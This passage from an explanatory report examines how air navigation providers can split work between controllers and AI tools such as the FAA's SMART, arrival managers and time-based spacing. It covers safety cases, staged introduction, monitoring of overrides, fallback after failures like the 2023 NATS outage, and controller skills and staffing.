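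*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) supports the AI Act's principle of human oversight but says such principles are unlikely to be enough. EASA's September paper also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "oversight" to mean two different things. It can mean that the controller has the authority to overrule the machine, or that the controller catches a certain share of its errors. A provider can give the controller full authority, as the law may require, without assuming in its calculations that the controller will catch any errors. The provider should count oversight as a mitigation only if it has specified in the safety case what the controller must notice, from what information and how quickly,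 and has measured how often controllers succeed in a trial at the same workload.

The team can see how much the safety case depends on the controller's checking by repeating the calculation without credit for it. For the checkable advice, the rate of unsafe clearances rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable, the evidence about the controller's checking has to be as strong as the evidence about the software.

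This calculation can also undervalue controllers, because it counts only the errors that the team thought of in advance. Before the Überlingen collision, a Karlsruhe controller tried to telephone a warning, which no calculation for the Zurich sector would have included. IFATCA wants safety assessments to measure how well people and tools can adapt to such surprises together. There is no standard measure of this, so a provider could remove a controller and make the sector less safe without changing the calculated failure rate.

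## A worked example: sequencing and runway spacing

Tools that help order and space aircraft are closer to service than tools that separate them, and some are already in use. They work on three timescales. Hours or days ahead, traffic managers adjust routes and departure times. In roughly the last hour of a flight, planning software called an arrival manager proposes the landing order. In the last few minutes, a spacing tool shows how closely one aircraft may follow another.

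| Range | What the software produces | Who can change it | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Routes and departure times | Traffic managers | Too much traffic in one sector |
| The last hour | Landing order and times | Traffic managers and controllers | Longer flights and wasted runway time |
| The last minutes | The smallest safe gap | Controllers, who can leave a larger gap | An aircraft too close to the one ahead |

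### Flow plans and SMART

The FAA's SMART software, built by the Boston company Air Space Intelligence, looks for congestion before flights depart. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Sean Duffy gives the example of spotting a problem 45 days ahead and moving some flights by five to ten minutes. Suppose ten flights are due at 9:00 on a runway that can handle one landing every 90 seconds. The last flight has to wait 13.5 minutes. If the airlines move some flights up to seven minutes earlier and others up to seven minutes later, the flights can arrive 90 seconds apart and land without waiting.

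The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. FAA staff and local leaders at air traffic control facilities should review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that works alongside existing systems.

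A flow plan affects separation indirectly, because it helps determine which aircraft reach a sector and when. Suppose 60 flights an hour enter a sector and each takes 12 minutes to cross it. The controller has an average of 12 aircraft in the sector at a time. If a plan sends another 15 flights an hour through the sector to avoid a storm, the average rises to 15. Traffic grows by 25%, but the number of pairs that could conflict grows by 59%, from 66 to 105. The controller may never have seen the recommendation behind the plan, and has few ways to undo it once the aircraft are in the air.

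At a House hearing on 1 December 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed. Nineteen flights bound for one Washington airport had to divert. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find other routes. That is plausible, but it is one case described afterwards. It also shows the risk of planning on a forecast, since a single error can put many flights in the wrong place at once.

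#### Whether people make every decision

The company's chief executive says that people make every decision. This seems correct for separation between aircraft. Bedford said that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and nobody has produced evidence that it instructs aircraft.

For the flow plans, the claim depends on how well people review the recommendations. A traffic manager with several hours can compare a proposed route with the weather and the expected number of aircraft in each sector. But nobody can repeat a calculation that uses 200 data streams, so a manager under pressure may simply approve the result.

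In a letter of 9 October, lawmakers raised this risk of over-reliance and asked the FAA to pause the tool (Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026). They asked how much weight staff should give its recommendations, whether staff can override one that local leadership has accepted, and whether the FAA records overrides. They also asked whether SMART counts as "high-impact" AI under a federal policy that requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for operators. In a statement quoted by the American public broadcaster NPR, the controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and so could not yet judge its effect on controllers.

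#### Its status in December 2026

The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September and planned to validate it for 90 days. On 10 November, after 50 days, it extended the tool to all 22 en-route centres. Bedford told the hearing that airlines and others had asked to test it on more routes, and that validation was continuing. When a congressman asked which benchmarks showed that the tool was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark.

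CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that 24 House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" and asked what would keep air traffic control reliable if it failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly. Representative Rick Larsen, who led the group, argued at the hearing that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, their unions would be saying so, but that lawmakers were hearing the opposite.

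The lawmakers' letter also mentions the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which kept departing flights on the ground for nearly five hours. There is no evidence that SMART caused it. Officials blamed ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), and sources told CBS News that a network update had led to a system crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

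The critics' better argument is that the FAA has not published its criteria for success. For a flow tool, one useful measure would be the difference between the number of aircraft it predicted for each sector and the number that arrived. Fewer delays would not be enough to show success if controllers also faced more unexpected peaks in traffic.

### Building an arrival order

Closer to the airport, the arrival manager puts expected arrivals into a landing order. An early American example is the Traffic Management Advisor. NASA developed the version for a single en-route centre, and the FAA deployed it. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes that version as an aid to both traffic managers and controllers.

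An arrival manager typically works in four steps:

1. It predicts when each aircraft would land if nothing delayed it.
2. It puts the aircraft in order, often first come, first served.
3. It adds the required gap between each pair, which gives every aircraft a landing time.
4. It shows controllers how much time each aircraft has to lose, and they choose how to lose it.

The gaps depend on the order because a lighter aircraft needs more room behind a heavy one. Suppose P and R are heavy and Q and S are medium. A medium aircraft must land at least 150 seconds after a heavy one, and all other pairs need at least 90 seconds. Without delays, P would land at 0:00, Q at 0:40, R at 1:30 and S at 2:10, in minutes and seconds.

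| Landing order | Last landing | Total delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S (first come, first served) | 6:30 | 8:40 | 4:20 |
| P, R, Q, S | 5:30 | 6:40 | 3:20 |
| Q, S, P, R | 5:10 | 7:20 | 3:40 |

The second order causes the least delay, while the third frees the runway soonest. First come, first served does worse on both counts, but it's easy to defend to an airline whose flight has to wait. The provider should choose between these aims when it sets up the tool, because otherwise it accepts whichever aim the developer built into the scoring formula.

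Predictions keep changing, so a tool that reordered the aircraft after every radar update would keep giving controllers new targets. Arrival managers therefore usually freeze the order at a set point before landing, after which only a person can change it.

Freezing the order early leaves more time to absorb delay. In the order P, R, Q, S, both Q and S have to lose 3 minutes 20 seconds. Thirty minutes from landing, an aircraft can do this by flying 10% slower. Ten minutes from landing, slowing by the same amount loses only 67 seconds. At 240 knots, the aircraft would have to fly about nine extra miles to lose the rest. But a prediction made thirty minutes ahead is more likely to be wrong, so an early freeze can lock in a poor order.

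#### When controllers override it

Controllers need to change the landing order when something happens that the software did not allow for. A passenger may be ill, a storm may block an arrival route, a pilot may be unable to fly at the planned speed, or an aircraft may break off its landing and have to rejoin the queue. Published figures on how often controllers override arrival managers are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how much these tools depend on controllers.

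Suppose S has a sick passenger and the controller moves it up to second place. The order becomes P, S, Q, R. S now lands at 2:30, three minutes sooner, and Q still lands at 4:00, but R lands at 5:30 instead of 1:30. If R is already close to the airport, it has to lose four minutes at short notice. The display should show R's delay before the controller confirms the change, because a different controller may be the one handling R.

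Arrival managers are usually described as advisory, and controllers still issue every heading and speed. But a frozen order stands unless somebody changes it, so a controller who does nothing has in effect accepted it. This resembles a veto with a much longer time limit. With twenty or thirty minutes, a controller can reasonably notice a bad order. If one is missed, it usually wastes time and fuel rather than endangering aircraft, because controllers still keep them separated.

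### Spacing by time instead of distance

Once the order is fixed, controllers must decide how closely each aircraft can follow the one ahead. Every aircraft leaves spinning air behind it, called wake turbulence, which can roll an aircraft that follows too closely. Service providers traditionally set the minimum gap in miles, based on the types of the two aircraft.

Keeping landing aircraft a fixed distance apart wastes runway time in a headwind. At 150 knots over the ground, an aircraft takes 96 seconds to cover a 4-mile gap. If a headwind slows it to 120 knots, the same gap takes 120 seconds, and landings fall from 37.5 to 30 an hour. Time-based separation keeps the 96 seconds and lets the distance shrink to 3.2 miles, so the wake still has as long to weaken as in calm air. EASA's use case, based on work by EUROCONTROL, describes time-based separation as already in use at certain airports.

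Controllers cannot convert seconds into miles for every pair of aircraft, so a tool draws two markers on the radar display behind the leading aircraft. One shows the minimum gap when the leader reaches the runway. The other shows the larger gap needed earlier, because the leader slows down first and the follower catches up.

Suppose both aircraft fly at 160 knots over the ground until they are 5 miles from the runway, and then at 120. A gap of 96 seconds is 4.3 miles at the higher speed and 3.2 miles at the lower one. If the controller set a gap of 3.2 miles while both were flying at 160 knots, the follower would be only 72 seconds behind, and the gap would shrink to 2.4 miles by the time the leader reached the runway.

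### How machine learning sets the buffer

A marker at 3.2 miles would be correct only if the follower flew exactly as predicted. But pilots slow down at different points and the wind differs from the forecast, so the tool adds a buffer.

Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 miles. A buffer of 0.35 miles is then 2.33 standard deviations, so a follower placed exactly on the marker has about a 1% chance of ending up too close. The displayed gap becomes 3.55 miles, or 106.5 seconds, and about 34 aircraft can land each hour. The buffer removes about half the benefit of switching from distance to time.

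A more accurate prediction allows a smaller buffer. If the standard deviation fell to 0.10 miles, a buffer of 0.23 miles would give the same 1% risk and allow about 35 landings an hour. A learned model that achieved this would give a busy airport one extra landing every hour the headwind lasted.

EUROCONTROL's Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool (COAST) trains such models for service providers. One model learns from radar tracks, flight data and weather records to predict how long a follower will take to fly the last part of its approach. Others learn how far flights tend to differ from that prediction and set the buffer accordingly, so a flight whose speed is hard to predict gets a larger buffer.

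The software then combines the wake gap with the other limits to set the spacing it shows. That spacing is never more than the old distance minimum for wake turbulence, and never less than the radar separation minimum or the distance that gives the leader time to leave the runway. The table applies these rules with a fixed buffer of 0.35 miles, and assumes that the radar minimum is 3 miles and that the leader always leaves the runway in time.

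| Ground speed | 96 seconds in miles | With the buffer | Gap shown | Landings per hour | With a fixed 4-mile gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 knots | 4.00 | 4.35 | 4.00 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 120 knots | 3.20 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| 90 knots | 2.40 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

#### What the 1% means

The example used a fixed limit of 96 seconds. EASA's use case instead compares the whole spread of time gaps with the spread that the old distance rule produces in light wind. For each aircraft type, the developers find the three gaps that 50%, 10% and 1% of those light-wind pairs fell below. With followers placed exactly on the new marker, no more than 50%, 10% and 1% of pairs, respectively, may fall below the same gaps.

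A pair in the lowest 1% is therefore not necessarily in danger. Some pairs were already that close under the old rule, and the tool must not make such gaps more common. The comparison also carries over any weakness in the old distances.

#### Why a bell curve is not enough

Real errors may not follow a bell curve, and the difference matters most for the rare, large ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.12 miles for the 95% of flights that are predictable, and 0.40 miles for the other 5%, which follow a different slowing procedure. The standard deviation for all flights together is still about 0.15 miles.

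| Result with a 0.35-mile buffer | One bell curve | Two groups of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that end up too close | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Pairs at least half a mile too close | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,200 |
| Too close, within the unusual 5% | – | 19% |

From the first row alone, the buffer would seem fine, but nearly a fifth of the unusual flights end up too close. A developer can find this only by looking at actual landings and splitting them into groups.

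EUROCONTROL does this with "coverage functions", which check the error rates separately for particular runways, winds, aircraft types and airlines, using landings the models did not train on. If a group meets the targets with enough confidence, the tool uses the learned models for it. Otherwise it uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning.

Rare aircraft will often fail this check for lack of data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of pairs fall below a limit, a developer needs about 300 landings with none below it. An aircraft type that lands twice a week would take nearly three years to provide them. EUROCONTROL allows a small tolerance above its targets, which somewhat reduces the number of landings needed. Until a type has enough data, it gets a larger gap, which reduces the airport's capacity but not safety.

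EASA also lists a requirement to compare the learned gaps with those from a physical model and to investigate the largest differences. This second check is useful because the learned model can match past landings well and still produce an absurd gap for an unusual combination of wind and aircraft.

### Singapore's departure countdown

Departing aircraft also need to be spaced apart. The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services* describes a prototype by the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore and the research organisation MITRE. When one aircraft takes off, a clock in the tower counts down to the earliest moment the next can safely follow.

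Singapore has 49 pairings of leading and following aircraft, presumably from seven groups of each, with required gaps of 60 to 180 seconds. An Airbus A320 must wait 100 seconds behind a Boeing 777, and a Boeing 737-300 must wait 160 seconds behind an Airbus A380.

A 2020 study found that controllers in Singapore may leave slightly longer gaps than the minimum, and that the gaps vary between controllers. If the average minimum were 100 seconds and controllers added 10 (an invented figure), a runway used only for departures would handle 33 aircraft an hour instead of 36. The authority expects the countdown to increase capacity and reduce mental work, but the newspaper reports no trial results. The authority plans to build the tool into its next air navigation system, due in the second half of the 2020s.

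A departure is easier to delay than an arrival because the departing aircraft is still on the ground. If the countdown looks wrong, the controller can hold the aircraft while somebody checks. But controllers may come to treat zero as permission for takeoff, even though the countdown may not allow for a vehicle on the runway or an aircraft ahead that climbs more slowly than expected. The tower controller still has to make the usual last scan of the runway.

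### The safety argument for a spacing tool

Formally, the controller has full authority over the gap. EASA rates the minimum-gap marker as Level 1A because it replaces a table of distances that controllers previously used. It rates the earlier, larger marker as Level 1B because controllers have not normally calculated that figure themselves and must rely on the tool. EASA therefore rates the whole system as Level 1B, under which the software only helps a person decide.

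But the controller has no practical way to recompute either marker. If a fault put the minimum marker at 3.25 miles instead of 3.55, the display would look normal, yet the chance that an aircraft following on the marker ends up too close would rise from 1% to 37%. The safety argument therefore cannot rely on the controller to catch such an error. It has to rely on the tool to set a large enough gap, and the provider has to be accountable for whether it does.

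| Claim | Who or what it relies on | Suitable evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marked gap is large enough | The tool | Local landings, checked by aircraft type, airline, runway and wind | An airline changes its approach speeds |
| The marker is for the right pair of aircraft | The tool and the controllers who update the order | Tests with late changes of order and wrong aircraft types | A controller swaps two arrivals without telling the software |
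| The follower stays outside the marker | The controller and the pilot | Simulations and recorded approaches | The follower catches up while the controller is busy |
| The tool stops using the learned models when it has too little data to support them | The tool | Tests with unfamiliar aircraft and missing wind reports | The software treats an old wind report as current |

The second claim connects spacing with the landing order. Suppose the tool expects two medium aircraft to land 90 seconds apart, but a controller has moved a heavy aircraft between them without updating the order. The second medium aircraft now needs to be 150 seconds behind the heavy one. At 120 knots over the ground, the marker is 3 miles behind the leader when it should be 5. An experienced controller might notice an error this large, because 3 miles behind a heavy aircraft looks wrong. The provider can assume that controllers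 will catch some of these errors if a simulation supports it.

EASA's use case identifies three hazards: wake turbulence encounters, mid-air collisions and runway collisions. Smaller gaps between aircraft could make each more likely. EUROCONTROL has prepared a general safety assessment with nine criteria, each requiring that a particular risk be no greater than under the old distance rule. Each provider must still do its own assessment, since winds, runways and airlines differ between airports.

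A controller who distrusts the marker can always leave a larger gap, which is a safer form of override than rejecting a turn. The larger gap reduces runway capacity but doesn't require a new solution. An extra half mile at 120 knots adds 15 seconds. The procedures should protect this freedom, because a supervisor who measures controllers by landings per hour could discourage them from using it.

Spacing tools are also easier to test than tools that resolve conflicts, because every landing produces a result. At 34 landings an hour for 14 hours a day, one runway provides about 10,000 pairs of successive landings in three weeks. That is enough to show whether the time gaps match the old ones for common aircraft. It may not show whether wake encounters have become more frequent, because they are much rarer than landings and the time gap is only a proxy for them.

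## Introducing the split, monitoring it and falling back

Once the regulator has approved the safety case, the provider can start using the system. The provider should not introduce it everywhere at once, because several figures in the safety case are estimates that only live traffic can confirm. The provider also has to plan how controllers will work when the system fails, perhaps after they have relied on it for years.

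### Introducing the system in stages

A provider can begin with shadow running, as in Project Bluebird's planned trial, and then expand the machine's role one step at a time. The table uses invented figures to show a possible sequence for a system that will eventually handle whole flights.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reviewers find at most 3 unsafe clearances in 3,000 | – |
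| Advice in one sector on quiet nights | Controllers have worked through 3,000 proposals | Reviewers find 8 unsafe proposals in 3,000 |
| Advice in the same sector by day | Every controller has practised a failure in the simulator | As above, or controllers run out of time to check |
| Machine runs some flights, at the manual traffic limit | Every handback for three months leaves at least four minutes | One handback comes too late to solve |
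| The same, with a higher traffic limit | – | A drill shows that controllers cannot get back to the manual limit in time |

The higher traffic limit comes last because, until then, the controller never has more aircraft than one person can handle if the machine stops.

A withdrawal limit has to allow for chance. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers should find about three in a batch of 3,000, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. If the true rate were three times higher, they would find eight or more about two-thirds of the time. A limit of five would catch the higher rate about 95% of the time, but it would also lead to the withdrawal of a satisfactory system in nearly one batch in five. Some single events, such as the software stopping without warning, justify withdrawal whatever the overall rate.

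Starting on quiet nights is safe, but evidence builds up slowly. At 30 proposals a night, it takes 100 nights to collect 3,000. Managers may want to move on sooner, as the FAA did with SMART, which is one reason to write the criteria down first. Withdrawing the system also gets harder once airlines have planned their schedules around the extra capacity, because the manager who switches it off has to answer for the delays. A supervisor should therefore be able to withdraw it immediately, and only the accountable manager should be able to bring it back.

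Even ordinary system changes reduce capacity. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) reports that a new system at Skopje delayed flights for two days in February 2026 and had some effect on a third day. Two weeks later, EUROCONTROL linked delays in France to an upgrade of the 4-FLIGHT control system. A provider should plan for less traffic at each changeover. IFATCA policy likewise treats controllers' training as a major factor in how much traffic they can handle until all of them have enough experience with a new system.

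### What to record

The withdrawal criteria only work if the provider records the relevant data from the first day of the split, and for some months beforehand as a baseline.

| Signal | What to log | Pattern that suggests a bad split |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The proposal, what the controller did instead, and the traffic at the time | Controllers keep rejecting the same kind of solution |
| Silent acceptances | Seconds between the proposal and its acceptance, or a veto period that ran out | Acceptances get faster as traffic grows |
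| Handbacks | Warning time, number at once, and time until the controller accepted | Flights come back in groups, or mostly in bad weather |
| Drift in predictions | Predicted and actual positions, by aircraft type | The average error for one type moves away from zero |
| Near misses | Losses of separation, short-term alerts and conflicts detected late | A growing share involves one machine-run and one controller-run flight |
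| Workarounds | Paper notes, duplicate entries and functions that controllers switch off | Most of a team avoids the same function |

The acceptance rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and to misread. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports, citing Delta Air Lines, that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations (86%). That could mean the advice was good and people rejected the few bad suggestions, or that they approved most of it without much thought.

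The provider has to review a sample of proposals afterwards to tell these apart. Suppose two sectors each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them unsound, and controllers in each sector reject 138.

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 120 of 980 | 136 of 980 |
| Acceptance rate | 86% | 86% |

The controllers in the second sector catch hardly any of the errors, but their acceptance rate is the same as in the first. Response times give an earlier warning. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and controllers typically accept after eight, they have either become much quicker or stopped checking. A simulator session with planted errors would show which.

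Drift can't be detected from a single flight. If errors in predicted ground speed have a standard deviation of 5 knots, a new bias of 1.5 knots is well within the normal variation. But the average error over 100 flights has a standard error of only 0.5 knots, so the same bias is easy to detect. The 100 flights should come from different days, because aircraft flying through the same badly forecast wind all show the same error.

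### More aircraft than one controller can handle

Automation that increases capacity also makes its own failure more dangerous. Suppose a controller working manually can handle 16 aircraft, and automation raises that by 25%, to 20. If the automation fails when the sector is full, the controller has four more aircraft than they can handle manually. The number of pairs that could conflict is 190 instead of 120, or 58% more.

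The excess takes time to clear. If each flight takes 15 minutes to cross the sector, 80 enter and 80 leave every hour. Assume the neighbouring sectors need five minutes to start holding traffic back.

| Flights allowed in after five minutes | Time from the failure until 16 aircraft remain |
|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes |
| 40 an hour | 11 minutes |
| 64 an hour, the normal manual rate | 20 minutes |

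Simply returning to the manual rate is therefore the slowest remedy. The calculation is also optimistic, because the limit of 16 is for a controller who has followed every flight. If the machine was handling half of them, the controller might manage only 12 at first. With 40 flights an hour coming in, the sector would reach 12 after 17 minutes.

Other ways to reduce the load are faster, but each needs somebody else with time to spare. The controller could transfer flights early to the next sector. If the aircraft are evenly spread, four of the 20 are within three minutes of leaving, so handing those over at once would leave 16. A standby controller could open a second position and take half the sector, which would give each controller ten aircraft but add a boundary between them. Holding departures on the ground helps only with flights that have not taken off.

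In the safety-case example, the machine left its flights on clearances that kept them apart for nearly four minutes. The first two remedies might work in that time, but holding back traffic at the boundary would not. A provider should therefore raise the limit to 20 only if it has a standby controller, a neighbour with room, or a second system that can take over the automated work. One standby controller for four sectors is enough if the sectors fail separately, but not if one fault stops the software in all four.

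Faults spread this way in the American network failure of 13 November 2026. The FAA reported instability at 17 of its 22 en-route centres, with nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. A ground stop kept other aircraft from taking off but could not help those already flying. Some radar and radio channels kept working, and controllers brought the airborne aircraft down safely.

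### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

The best-documented recent return to manual working followed a software failure that did not involve AI. On one of the busiest days of 2023 for passengers, the NATS software that extracts the UK part of the route from each flight plan and sends it to controllers' workstations stopped working. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

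The main system could not process the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and disconnected itself so that it would not send controllers corrupt data. The backup then received the same plan. It had its own power supply and stood in a different room, but it ran the same software, so it shut down too. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

| Local time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
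|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | No limit |
| 11:00 | First restrictions | 360 |
| 12:30 | Restrictions tighten | 60 |
| 13:00 | Restrictions tighten again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | Restrictions end | No limit |

In a typical busy hour, the software processed up to 800 plans. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour by hand. Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but this data became less accurate as flights changed their speed, route or level. Staff therefore used most of the manual capacity to update the data for flights already in the air.

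The fallback worked as far as safety was concerned, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The review's panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS told the panel that restoring 80% of the processing capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. This one failure cost as much as employing them for seven to nine years, and the last major outage the panel mentions was nearly nine years earlier. The financial case against hiring them is therefore weaker than it first appears. But NATS also expected that much typing to introduce dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that full manual cover was not justified.

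Part of the delay came from getting help late. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. NATS contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. A provider that relies on a supplier's software to control traffic needs the supplier's experts on call whenever the sector holds more aircraft than controllers can handle alone.

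Controllers at first had hours of stored data, but a controller who loses conflict-resolving software has minutes. The panel also found that when the regulator chose which new systems to audit, it did not normally consider how much capacity a fallback would leave, and recommended that it do so. The safety case for automation that raises a sector's limit should include that remaining capacity.

### Maastricht's separate fallback

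Maastricht maintains a backup system that controllers can switch to if the main one fails. An earlier version had its own positions for controllers, supervisors and flight-data staff, according to Tcler's Wiki, a site for users of a programming language. These positions received aircraft tracks, flight plans and conflict warnings, and covered both planned and unplanned outages.

Frequentis (2023) announced in August that it would supply new fallback positions. Airports International reports that these will mirror the main positions and take their data from a separate fallback flight-data system. Controllers would see a familiar display in an emergency and need less extra training. The centre's director says the arrangement will maintain capacity as well as safety, but the announcement gives no figure for how many flights the fallback positions can handle.

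This design is better than a backup that repeats the main system's error, provided the two flight-data systems do not share the faulty code. It would not by itself solve the problem of the four extra aircraft, because a fallback that restores the display and flight data, but not the software that chooses clearances, leaves the controller to handle 20 aircraft manually.

The provider also has to practise switching to the fallback, which can cause delays. A Saturday test of a radar fallback system at Bremen did so in the same week as the delays at Skopje. A provider that skips such tests to avoid delays won't know whether the fallback works until it needs it.

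### Keeping controllers in practice

All of these fallbacks depend on controllers still being able to do the work. Unused skills fade, as controllers reported during the pandemic, but the evidence doesn't show how fast. The speed matters because some margins are tiny. The busy controller in the time budget for a handback had one second to spare.

In an August 2026 article on allAfrica, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, describes a survey for her doctorate in aviation law. She questioned controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. They reported complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills, and said automation failures increased their workload. Most used workarounds to get past the limits of their systems, and some of these reduced the separation between aircraft. No participant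 knew how their own operation already used AI.

The survey is useful for finding problems, but it can't establish their size. The article omits the number of controllers who took part, and their skills were self-reported rather than tested. Hendrikse began with a rise in South African incidents, including a 69% increase in general aviation accidents in 2021–22. That is weak evidence against automation, because the comparison year fell during the pandemic and light aircraft often fly without air traffic control.

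One remedy is refresher training in a simulator. In a 2024 working paper, IFATCA proposed training in automation failure and fallback at least once a year, and suggested that more frequent practice would make controllers confident enough to manage a failure safely. *ARGOS*, a set of 2023 slides from Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, lists high-intensity training as a way to maintain competency, and the centre expects automation to free more time for the simulator.

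The other is to work live traffic manually at set times. If a sector with a limit of 20 aircraft works manually for one hour in ten, its average limit falls by only 2%, to 19.6. Choosing quiet hours would avoid that loss, but the controller would practise on easy traffic. A provider therefore needs both live sessions and the simulator, which can supply heavy traffic and failures. The regular skill tests suggested earlier can show whether the sessions are frequent enough.

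### Staffing, consent and recorded data

Providers and unions both say that people should stay in charge, but they disagree about what that requires. In its slides, Maastricht says that controllers have taken part from the start, and presents automation as "not a threat" because it removes routine work. Because the slides come from the employer, they are better evidence of how the centre consulted its controllers than of whether the controllers agree.

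Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that a US congressman said he had been told controllers received no training on SMART before local airports adopted it. His claim is second-hand, and the tool is meant for traffic managers. The controllers' union NATCA says it was left out of SMART. Its president, Nick Daniels, wants the people who operate the system to "have a seat at the table", according to the Aviation Innovation Coalition, an industry group that NATCA has joined. He is asking for consultation rather than a right to refuse. A provider could go a little further by letting controllers help set the withdrawal criteria.

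*Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026) reports Daniels's complaint that an earlier $30 billion request for modernisation included no additional funding for controllers. Daniels has an obvious interest in controllers' pay, but the need for staff during a fallback supports part of his case. If automation lets one controller do the work of two and the provider then cuts the second post, nobody is left to open another position when the automation fails. IFATCA similarly opposes increasing workload without proof that controllers and machines together can handle it safely, including in abnormal situations.

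Monitoring could cause a further dispute, because a log of overrides and response times also records each controller's performance. The provider needs the log to detect a poor split. But controllers who expect managers to use it for discipline may accept proposals they would otherwise question, which would make the data misleading and weaken the safety check. The two automation policies that IFATCA reviewed in 2024 cover liability and training but not this kind of record. The provider and the union should therefore agree before the first live stage on who can see names, how long the provider keeps them and what it may use them for. Analysts could look for patterns in data without names, and identify a controller only to investigate a specific incident.
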